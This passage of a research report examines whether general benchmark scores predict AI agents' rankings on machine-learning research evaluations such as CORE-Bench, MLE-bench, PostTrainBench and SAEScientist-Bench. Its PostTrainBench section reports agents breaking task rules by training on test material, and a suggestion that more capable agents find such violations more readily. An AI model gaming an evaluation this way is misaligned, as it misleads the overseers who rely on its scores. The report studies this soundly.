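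The paper also includes something close to a static test. To choose a judge, Starace and colleagues had several models mark existing replication attempts, one requirement at a time, and compared the marks with those of human experts. The judge reads the paper and the relevant files, then marks each requirement as pass or fail without running anything. On F1, a measure of accuracy, random guessing scored 0.49, while o3-mini scored about the same as o1 and well above GPT-4o. As an agent in BasicAgent, however, o3-mini scored a fifth of what o1 did and finished behind GPT-4o, and its run logs show frequent trouble with tools. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but o3-mini was evidently far better at recognising a correct replication than at producing one.

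Even a cheaper version of PaperBench is a loose guide to the full test. PaperBench Code-Dev skips running the code and marks only whether it looks correct, which removes the need for a GPU and cuts the cost of marking by about 85%. For o1, Starace and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.48 between the two, so the cheap score accounted for about 23% of the variation in the full one. They also fitted a line:

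full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points.

o1's average Code-Dev score was 43.4%, for which the line gives 24.5%, almost exactly its actual average in IterativeAgent. A fitted line always does well at the average. Its errors on individual papers can be much larger. All of this concerns a single model, so it remains open whether Code-Dev would put different models in the right order.

### CORE-Bench: the largest group in one scaffold

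*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, so only part of the benchmark concerns machine learning. Half of the papers form the test set. At the hardest level, the agent receives a paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a neural network's test accuracy after its tenth round of training. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times, and an answer counts as correct if it falls within the range predicted from those runs. The agent passes a task only if all of its answers are correct.

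At the easiest level, the agent is given the output of a finished run and has little to do beyond reading it. GPT-4o scored 60% at this level and 21% at the hardest level with CORE-Agent, a scaffold that Siegel and colleagues adapted to the benchmark. With AutoGPT, the general-purpose scaffold they started from, it scored 36% and 7%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 44% and 16% with CORE-Agent, so it beat the stronger GPT-4o with AutoGPT at both levels.

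The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team later ran many more models on the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard. HAL lists 17 models, in 24 configurations, that used the same scaffold, *CORE-Agent*. Far fewer models share a scaffold on MLE-bench or PaperBench. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on four of the 17 to compare its results with the developers' own figures. The last column shows the same four models in a second scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent.

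| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond (%) | CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent (%) | CORE-Bench Hard in HAL Generalist Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 84.8 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.5 | 26.7 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 73.2 | 51.1 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 71.7 | 6.7 | 4.4 |

The rank correlation between GPQA Diamond and CORE-Bench Hard, calculated for this report from these scores, is 0.2 with CORE-Agent and −0.1 with the second scaffold. With CORE-Agent, the three models released from March to August rank in exactly opposite order on the two benchmarks, a correlation of −1. These correlations are illustrations rather than estimates. Three models would fall into reverse order by chance one time in six, and the GPQA scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are effectively tied. The models' settings may also differ between the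 benchmarks, since GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort on CORE-Bench and Epoch AI's table identifies models only by name.

GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.1 by 11 points on GPQA Diamond, but it solved 12 of the 45 CORE-Bench tasks, while Opus 4.1 solved 23. The CORE-Bench gap is about two and a half standard errors, so this reversal is harder to dismiss as chance than those in the other pairs.

Release date, which requires no testing, predicts CORE-Agent scores only moderately well. Across the 17 models, with one reasoning setting for each, its rank correlation with the score is 0.46, and among the eight released from August to November 2025 it is 0.28 (both calculated here). The first figure has a wide interval, from about zero to 0.78. Newer models don't always score higher, partly because some are smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025, scored 11%, whereas the larger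 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 36%. A static benchmark would have to pick up such differences to predict scores better than release date does.

These data end in November 2025. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team has paused adding new models, according to a notice on the site's front page.

### The same models in other scaffolds

The full leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows how well one scaffold's ranking predicts another's. Twenty of the 24 configurations also ran on the same tasks in the HAL Generalist Agent. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated for this report, is 0.73. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks, though for other groups of models.

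The correlation depends on the choice of reasoning settings. With one setting for each of the 14 models, it is 0.86 using the standard setting for the four Claude models that have two, and 0.70 using the high setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet causes much of the difference. At high reasoning effort, it scored 24% with CORE-Agent but 38% with the Generalist Agent, the highest score with that scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard at 0.85 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95), the highest of their nine benchmarks.

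Agreement can be much worse among strong models. In December 2025, HAL's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, had nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score by switching it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. HAL's *Claude Code* page has results for four models. The CORE-Agent column below gives the better score from each model's two reasoning settings.

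| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 |

The model that scores best with CORE-Agent scores worst with Claude Code, and the rank correlation between the columns is −0.4 (calculated here). The HAL team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. The team designed its leaderboard assuming that one scaffold would be fair to all models, and it concedes in its post that this may no longer be true.

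The post also describes grading errors that went unnoticed while agents were failing most tasks. Some correct answers were marked wrong because of tiny rounding differences, and some questions had more than one valid reading. After the team re-graded eight tasks by hand and dropped one that was no longer reproducible, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, repaired the benchmark more thoroughly. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as an answer the agent could read from an existing file without running the code. A task with that kind of shortcut can be solved by reading alone, so it could make a static test seem to predict research ability better than it does. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks.

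The scaffold still mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 scored 95% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, but 51% in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, 49 points above GPT-5.4, but in OpenCode, an open-source agent, their scores differed by only one task.

The scaffolds also failed for different reasons. Nadgir and colleagues traced 56 failures to their causes. More than half of CORE-Agent's failures came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity. Most of OpenCode's came from software that would not install or from repeated repairs that used up the time.

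These results suggest that GPT-5 may have done poorly against Claude Opus 4.1 because the CORE-Agent scaffold suited it badly. On v1.1, GPT-5 scored 85% in Codex CLI, although the tasks had changed as well as the scaffold, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Its GPQA score may have been a better sign of what it could do than its score with CORE-Agent. A static test can correlate weakly with a research evaluation because the evaluation elicited the models' abilities poorly, as well as because the test is a poor predictor.

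### Why mixed leaderboards cannot settle the question

Public leaderboards have more entries than any single paper. The MLE-bench leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain had 26 entries by February 2026, and the best medal rate had risen from 17% to 78%. Most entrants used their own scaffold, so few models can be compared in the same one. The largest group in one scaffold is still the original four models in AIDE. The next largest is three, in R&D-Agent, where o1-preview won medals in 22% of attempts, a combination of o3 and GPT-4.1 in 30%, and GPT-5 in 35%. Medal rates in this group rose with release date, but GPT-5 had 12 hours per competition and the other two had 24.

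The table below lists models that appear in more than one entry. Running times differ between some entries, and a few scaffolds also use a second model for part of the work.

| Main model | Entries | Lowest medal rate (%) | Highest medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 29.3 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 38.7 | 59.6 |
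| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 4 | 50.7 | 61.3 |

With so much overlap, the choice of entries can determine the correlation. Three models here also have GPQA scores in the CORE-Bench comparison. Among entries with a 12-hour limit, the medal rates are 38.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 35.1% for GPT-5 and 29.3% for DeepSeek-R1 in a scaffold called ML-Master. Their GPQA Diamond scores follow the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. With R1 in InternAgent instead, its medal rate is 36.4%, which puts it ahead of GPT-5 and lowers the correlation to 0.5.

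Taking each model's best entry doesn't solve the problem, because popular models get more attempts and engineering effort, and later entrants can borrow from earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has four entries from October to December 2025, and the latest scored highest. A model with no recent entries may look weak only because its scaffold is old.

A composite score such as the ECI has the same problem. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR time horizon, so a 20-point gap is large. On MLE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won medals in 7.6% of attempts with the AIDE scaffold, and GPT-5 won them in 35% to 40% with much newer scaffolds. This increase is consistent with the gap in the index, but an unknown part of it comes from better scaffolds. Switching from AIDE to R&D-Agent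 raised o1-preview's medal rate by 5 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed by up to 21 percentage points between scaffolds.

The leading entry on the leaderboard, Disarray, combines four language models, so there is no single static benchmark score to compare it with. Disarray and the runner-up are also marked as having used leaked test answers, which their developers acknowledge. The best result without that mark is 61%. Chan and colleagues list four competitions in which the supplied files reveal information about the answers, and three others in which the best and median human scores are so close that a tiny improvement can decide a medal. They have postponed fixing these problems until a second version of the benchmark so that existing entries remain comparable.

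### When models solve nearly everything

Using the same scaffold for every model doesn't make rankings agree across tests once a test is saturated. Nadgir and colleagues ran 12 agents in Codex CLI, all using OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on CORE-Bench v1.1 and on a sister set of 19 tasks drawn mainly from engineering and physics. Scores ranged from 85% to 97% on v1.1 and from 84% to 100% on the sister set. The rank correlation between the two, calculated for this report, is 0.07. GPT-5.3-Codex tied for first place on v1.1 but scored the same as the much older GPT-5 on the sister set.

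The two sets pose the same kind of task, so the low correlation between them mostly reflects how close the agents' scores are. On the sister set, each task accounts for more than five percentage points of the score. If one set of replication tasks can't predict the ranking on another, there is no reason to expect GPQA Diamond to predict it.

GPQA Diamond has also become too easy to separate the leading models. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), dated September 1, the top eleven models scored between 93.2% and 95.5%, a difference of about five questions. Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $10 per million input tokens, tied with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which costs 75 cents. For models this strong, the order on either test largely depends on a few questions or tasks, so comparing the rankings requires harder tests of both kinds.

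## Rankings on open-ended machine learning research

In MLE-bench, PaperBench and CORE-Bench, the agent works towards something that already exists: a place on an old leaderboard, a published result, or the output of someone else's code. In RE-Bench, PostTrainBench and SAEScientist-Bench, the agent is given a goal and has to find its own method, which is closer to what researchers do. Results on these open-ended tests track general ability at least roughly, since new versions of a model mostly beat their predecessors. There is much less evidence that general benchmark scores predict how models of the same age rank, and the only direct comparison with a general index covers four models.

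### RE-Bench: the leader depends on the time allowed

Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in 2024. Its seven tasks are research engineering problems, such as speeding up a program that runs on a GPU, repairing a damaged language model, or using small experiments to predict how best to train a larger model. The agent starts from a working but weak solution, which scores 0, and an expert's reference solution scores 1. A result halfway between them scores 0.5, and one that beats the reference scores more than 1.

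Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks. They scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. When experts and agents each had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

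Those agents used models from 2024, and newer ones are far stronger. Even so, the reversal means that forecasters predicting a research score have to specify the time limit as well as the scaffold. Wijk and colleagues tested too few models to calculate a useful rank correlation with any static test, but forecasters have since tried to predict RE-Bench scores from general benchmarks.

### PostTrainBench: ten hours to train a small model

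Post-training turns a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this work. The agents got a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful GPU, but no starter code or training data. They could use any method, as long as they didn't train on the test questions or hand in a different model.

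The four base models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and each is paired with seven target tests, so each agent faces 28 combinations. The tests cover contest mathematics (AIME), school mathematics (GSM8K), science (GPQA), coding (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), creative writing and medical dialogue.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on HumanEval. Before this training, Gemma solved none of a first sample of 20 problems. The agent found coding exercises online, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and started a training run that timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and trained again. It then fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the trained model from loading, and the model scored 28.7%. A last round of training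 raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven test results:

weight of a test ∝ 1 / (official model's score − untrained model's score).

The "official" models are the instruction-following versions that the developers of the four base models released. A test gets more weight when official post-training produces a smaller gain on it. AIME, with a gain of 27.5 points, has a weight of about 23%, while function calling, with a gain of 83.5 points, has about 7%.

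The untrained models scored 7.5% and the official ones 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%, and the later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Expert teams made the official models under different conditions. They used thousands of GPU-hours and wanted good general assistants, whereas the agent has ten hours and a single test to improve.

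Rank and colleagues expect the improvement from 7.5% to about 30% to be the easy part. Base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format, and a little training fixes that. Most of the differences between agents so far may therefore reflect routine engineering rather than skill at inventing methods.

### New versions beat old ones, but contemporaries are hard to separate

A new version of a model usually scores higher than its predecessor on general tests, so comparing versions is a rough check on whether general progress carries over to machine learning research. The table pairs older and newer models from the same family, run in the same scaffold.

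| Scaffold | Older model | Score (%) | Newer model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4 |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3 Pro | 14.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 |
| OpenCode | GLM-4.7 | 7.5 | GLM-5 | 13.9 |
| OpenCode | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.2 | Kimi K2.5 | 10.3 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M2.1 | 9.3 | MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5 |
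| Codex CLI | GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 20.2 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.2 Codex | 17.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (medium effort) | 13.8 |

The newer model did better in six of the eight pairs, and both exceptions are from OpenAI. In the Gemini pair, the PostTrainBench score rose by almost half, while the ECI rose only slightly. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that reported Epoch AI's figures in May 2026, gave 157 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is within the 90% interval for the older model (151.5 to 158.4).

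The rankings differ most from general benchmark scores for models with publicly available weights. Rank and colleagues note that GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking do well on other benchmarks, yet their agents scored between 7.2% and 9.3%, about what the base models score with no training. The scaffold may explain some of the shortfall. All three models used OpenCode, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored only 7.7%, compared with 19.7% in Codex CLI.

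The order of the leading agents depends heavily on the function-calling test. It has the smallest weight, but agents gain so much on it that it accounts for about a third of Claude Opus 4.6's improvement over the untrained models. The last column below, calculated here from the published scores, leaves out this test and rescales the other six weights.

| Entry | All seven tests (%) | Without function calling (%) |
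|---|---|---|
| Official models | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 | 18.8 |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1 | 19.4 |

Without function calling, the five best agents are within about a point of each other, and GPT-5.4 moves from fourth place to first. For these five agents, the rank correlation between the two columns is zero. None of the five does better than the untrained base models given a few worked examples in the prompt.

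Function-calling results also vary widely between runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on this test, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. If that standard deviation covers its three runs, two of them must have scored close to zero and one close to 90%. If all three had matched the best one, the agent's overall score would have been about 24%, the highest in the table.

A static benchmark could hardly predict an order that depends on such luck. The top places are uncertain even in the overall scores, where Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 3 points, about 1.7 standard errors over three runs each. More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but one pass through the 28 combinations with Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in model fees and up to $840 for the GPU.

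### Stopping early and breaking the rules

Most agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. Rank and colleagues found that longer runs within each scaffold tended to score higher. They also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped the experiment because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8% at its default medium effort, while the older GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at the same setting. The newer model may have scored lower because it stopped early. Its runs lasted 53 minutes on average, compared with about four hours for the older model. At high effort, GPT-5.3 Codex ran for an hour and 39 minutes and scored 17.8%.

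But time alone doesn't explain the ranking. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did worse at high effort (17.2%) than at medium, even though its runs lasted almost an hour and a half longer. Rank and colleagues suspect that it filled its context window more often and had to keep summarising its work. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for all ten. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without a usable model, and its average of 7.4% was slightly below that of the untrained models.

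Rule-breaking also affects the scores, because a language model checks each run and any run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score. An audit of the more recently added agents found 23 cases of contamination across five of them, mostly training on test material in some form. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most, with 12 cases in 84 runs. Eight of those cases involved HumanEval, which accounted for only 12 of its runs. The penalties may be one reason Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% on HumanEval, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no violations, averaged 40.2%.

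Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules. The evidence for a general link between capability and violations is thin, since the second-place agent had none. If the link exists, it would weaken the agreement between general scores and this benchmark, because penalties would lower the most capable models' scores the most. Undetected violations would instead raise those models' scores.

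They also affect comparisons with human work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's official version. The same agent often trained on that test's evaluation data, apparently without realising it. Another agent beat the official version of SmolLM3-3B on the same test, by 91% to 84%.

### SAEScientist-Bench: finding a concept inside a model

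*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a different part of AI research, working out what a trained model has learned. A language model turns each piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as cats or Portuguese text.

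In each of the 20 tasks, the agent gets a concept and must find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, another Google model. The agent writes test sentences, and a tool reports how strongly features respond to them. In one task, the concept was "cat". Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats, but its activation rose to 44 on "Copycat killer". The feature was detecting the letters c-a-t, so Opus 5 rejected it and found the right one.

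After the agent submits a feature, the evaluators compute three scores. Activation rank measures how prominent the feature is, compared with one that experts chose:

activation rank = 100 × 2*r*(expert) / (*r*(agent) + *r*(expert)),

where *r* is a feature's average position when all features are sorted by how strongly they respond to texts that express the concept. If the expert's feature is 10th on average and the agent's is 490th, the score is 100 × 20/500, or 4.

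Selectivity measures whether the feature responds more to texts that express the concept than to control texts, including misleading ones such as an English sentence about Portugal. It is 100 if the feature responds more to every text with the concept than to any control, and 0 if the feature does no better than chance.

The third score, steering, tests whether a feature causes Gemma to express the concept. The evaluators add the feature to Gemma's internal state while it writes. A good Portuguese feature, for example, makes Gemma answer English questions in Portuguese. GPT-4o then rates how strongly the concept appears in the output, from 0 to 4. The score is the gain over the better of two controls, as a percentage of the maximum rating of 4.

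Ten agents made three runs each. The overall score is the plain average of the three parts.

| Agent | Overall | Activation rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
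| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The agents came close to the experts on selectivity but reached only about half the experts' steering score. The steering comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Their search tool shows how features respond to text but not how they affect Gemma's output, so the agents had to choose features without trying to steer with them. Some of the experts' features came from a public collection of features already known to steer well.

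The parts of the benchmark rank the agents differently. Across the ten agents, activation rank has a rank correlation of 0.88 with selectivity but only 0.44 with steering (calculated here). A static benchmark that perfectly predicted the order on activation rank would therefore predict the order on steering only weakly.

Steering attempts also tend to either succeed or fail outright. In one set of runs on the Portuguese task, three agents submitted features that scored between 84 and 89, and the other seven scored zero. Individual agents were inconsistent too, choosing the same feature in all three runs on only 20% to 55% of tasks. Counting each agent's best run per task instead of its average moves GLM-5.2 from seventh to fourth on steering and Kimi K3 from second to fifth.

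Persistence explains less of the difference in scores here than on PostTrainBench. Agents could make unlimited queries, but the number of different test sentences they wrote has a rank correlation of −0.2 with their overall scores (also calculated for this report). GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most, 115 per task, and came seventh, while Kimi K3 came first with 39.

Misreading results did more damage. On the Portuguese task, for example, Claude Opus 5 compared the same passage in three languages, then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English version than to the Portuguese one.

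### A correlation of 0.8 from four models

Tan and colleagues also compared their results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure that combines several benchmarks into one number. They used the four models with index scores measured at a comparable, high level of reasoning effort.

| Model | Intelligence Index (version 4.2) | SAEScientist-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.4 |
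| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.6 |

The rank correlation is 0.8, which Tan and colleagues call strong. The separate parts have correlations of 1.0 for selectivity, 0.4 for activation rank and 0.4 for steering.

With only four models, these numbers carry little information. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways. One matches the index exactly and three differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a test unrelated to the index would reach at least 0.8 one time in six. It would reach at least 0.4 in 9 of the 24 rankings.

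The perfect correlation for selectivity depends on Grok 4.6 (90.11) ranking above GPT-5.6 Sol (90.03), but the standard deviation between runs is more than ten times the difference between their scores. If the two models swapped places, the correlation would fall to 0.8.

The disagreement over Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash isn't clear evidence against the index either, because the two models are one point apart on it and ran in different scaffolds. Sol worked in Codex, while the other three models worked in Cursor, a commercial coding tool.

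Kimi K3, the benchmark's top agent, is not among the four. Adding it would change the correlation by an amount that depends on its place on the index.

| Kimi K3's place among the five models on the index | Rank correlation with SAEScientist-Bench |
|---|---|
| First | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 0.2 |
| Fifth | −0.1 |

Some evidence suggests that Kimi K3 would rank low on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 57 in July, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 61 in early September. These scores may come from different versions of the index or different reasoning settings, and Sol's 61 is 13 points above its score in the table of four models. But if Kimi K3 also ranked below Sol with the same version and settings, the correlation across the five models would be at most 0.2.

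### General scores move too

Rankings on general benchmarks can be as uncertain as rankings on research evaluations. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 61 on the Intelligence Index, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 166 for Astra and 162 for Sol. The Intelligence Index therefore predicts a tie on a research evaluation, while the ECI predicts a clear lead for Astra.

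A model's score on a single index can also change over time. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give both it and Gemini 4 Argon 166. Correlations should therefore use scores from one edition of an index, especially when the leading models are only a few points apart.

Refusals can distort even a simple static score. Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions as a precaution. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, it ranked second on GPQA Diamond, with 93.2%, when an older Claude model answered the questions it had refused. When refusals were counted as failures, it ranked 94th, with 55.6%. Both rankings are valid, but a forecast of research performance based on the lower one would badly underrate the model unless it also refused research tasks.

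### Other open-ended tests from 2026

*FrontierCS 2* (2026) covers research and development in computer science and borrows the ECI's statistical method. It places 12 agents and all its tasks on one scale, where an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task whose difficulty equals the agent's strength. Ten points equal one unit of log-odds, so an agent whose strength exceeds a task's difficulty by 10 points should pass it about 73% of the time. For each run, the fit uses both the parts of the task on which the agent beat a human reference solution and the overall margin between their results, so a near miss counts for more than an attempt that falls far short.

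This scale uses the same method as the ECI but is based on *FrontierCS 2*'s own results, so an agent's high rank on it does not show that the two agree. About half of the tasks are harder than the level at which the best agent has an even chance of success, which leaves room for stronger models to score higher. *FrontierCS 2* is therefore more promising than a saturated benchmark for studying correlations among frontier models.

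METR (2026) recommends another source, public contests in which people have improved on each other's work for years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Evaluators can use the record of past improvements to estimate roughly how much human effort each gain took, and compare an agent's contribution with it. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark based on this contest, in which the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up, even with hints. No reference solution limits how well an agent can score in such a contest, but it is a single task, so models may rank differently on other kinds of research.

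## Choosing the cheap scores: knowledge, reasoning, coding and composite indices

A forecaster can try to predict research scores from a test of knowledge, reasoning or coding, or from an index that combines many tests. The most useful comparison of these predictors tests how well they predict METR's time horizon, which partly measures machine learning engineering. An index predicted the horizon better than most single benchmarks did, and GPQA Diamond came fairly close to the index. But the errors were large enough to put models of similar strength in the wrong order.

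### What an MMLU score measures

MMLU is the best-known knowledge test. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to the 14,042 questions in its test set. They used a standard model from educational testing, item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, a model one unit stronger has a 73% chance.

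Paquin and Jain conclude that the total score reflects recall of facts more than reasoning. They treat questions in STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) as a rough measure of reasoning, and all other questions as a rough measure of recall. Non-STEM questions make up 78% of the test, so they dominate the total. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 46 were also in the top 50 on non-STEM questions. Only 39 were in the top 50 on STEM questions, so someone who used the total to pick 50 models for technical work would have included 11 from outside the STEM top 50.

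The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. There are fewer STEM questions, so rankings based on them are noisier. When Paquin and Jain ranked the models on random sets of questions of the same size, 14% of the top 50 changed. With random sets of whole subjects, 22% changed, the same share as with the actual STEM split. The split is also a poor guide to which questions need reasoning, since it puts Formal Logic with the non-STEM subjects and College Biology, which takes a lot of memorising, with STEM.

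STEM and non-STEM ability had a correlation of 0.965 across the 1,000 models, partly because the models range from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters. Even so, for most of them, a separate STEM score would add little information to the total score. The exceptions include models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its non-STEM ability. The two abilities may be less closely linked in frontier models, since most of these are now reasoning models and the audit covers no closed models.

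The audit also shows how guessing can distort comparisons. At first, stronger models seemed to lose far more accuracy than weak ones as questions required more reasoning steps. The correlation between ability and this loss was −0.77 (more negative means a steeper loss). But simulated models with no such weakness gave −0.90, because a weak model that is already guessing has little accuracy left to lose. Once Paquin and Jain built the 25% guessing rate into the model, only a small effect remained. Anyone using a multiple-choice score as a predictor should correct it for guessing beforehand.

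### Scores before post-training say little about the finished agent

A developer who wants to know whether a model will make a good agent can, early on, test only the base model. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, checked whether the usual tests help at that stage. Using published results for 12 models, they compared the base versions' scores on general tests such as MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (short programs) with the finished versions' scores on agentic tests such as SWE-bench Verified.

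Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, but it fixed bugs about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which both scored above 92. Qin and colleagues then correlated five general tests with four agentic ones, and most correlations were negative.

These results show that MMLU is of little use for choosing among base models that are already good, but they don't mean that knowledge makes a model a worse agent. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, and this narrow range alone would weaken the correlations. With 12 models or fewer, the sign of a correlation can also easily be due to chance. In addition, the models were post-trained between the two tests, and a base model's score can't predict how well post-training will go.

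Qin and colleagues propose splitting successful agent runs into single questions that a base model can answer. A planning question gives the task and the steps so far, and asks which plan for the next step is best. A language model creates the wrong options by altering the correct plan, for example by deleting a step or changing the order. An action question asks for the next command. Other questions test particular skills, such as finding the faulty lines in a file.

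The software engineering part has 3,727 questions, and almost half of them come from work that machine learning researchers do. Qin and colleagues took 489 code repositories from recent machine learning conferences and asked how to install and run them. Installing and running code is also a large part of CORE-Bench. The table gives results for six of the 14 base models, and its first three columns of scores come from these installation questions.

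| Base model | Choose the setup plan (%) | Write the next command (%) | Choose the fix for an error (%) | Find the faulty code (%) | Average of all eight tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 84.0 | 40.7 | 85.7 | 33.6 | 52.6 |
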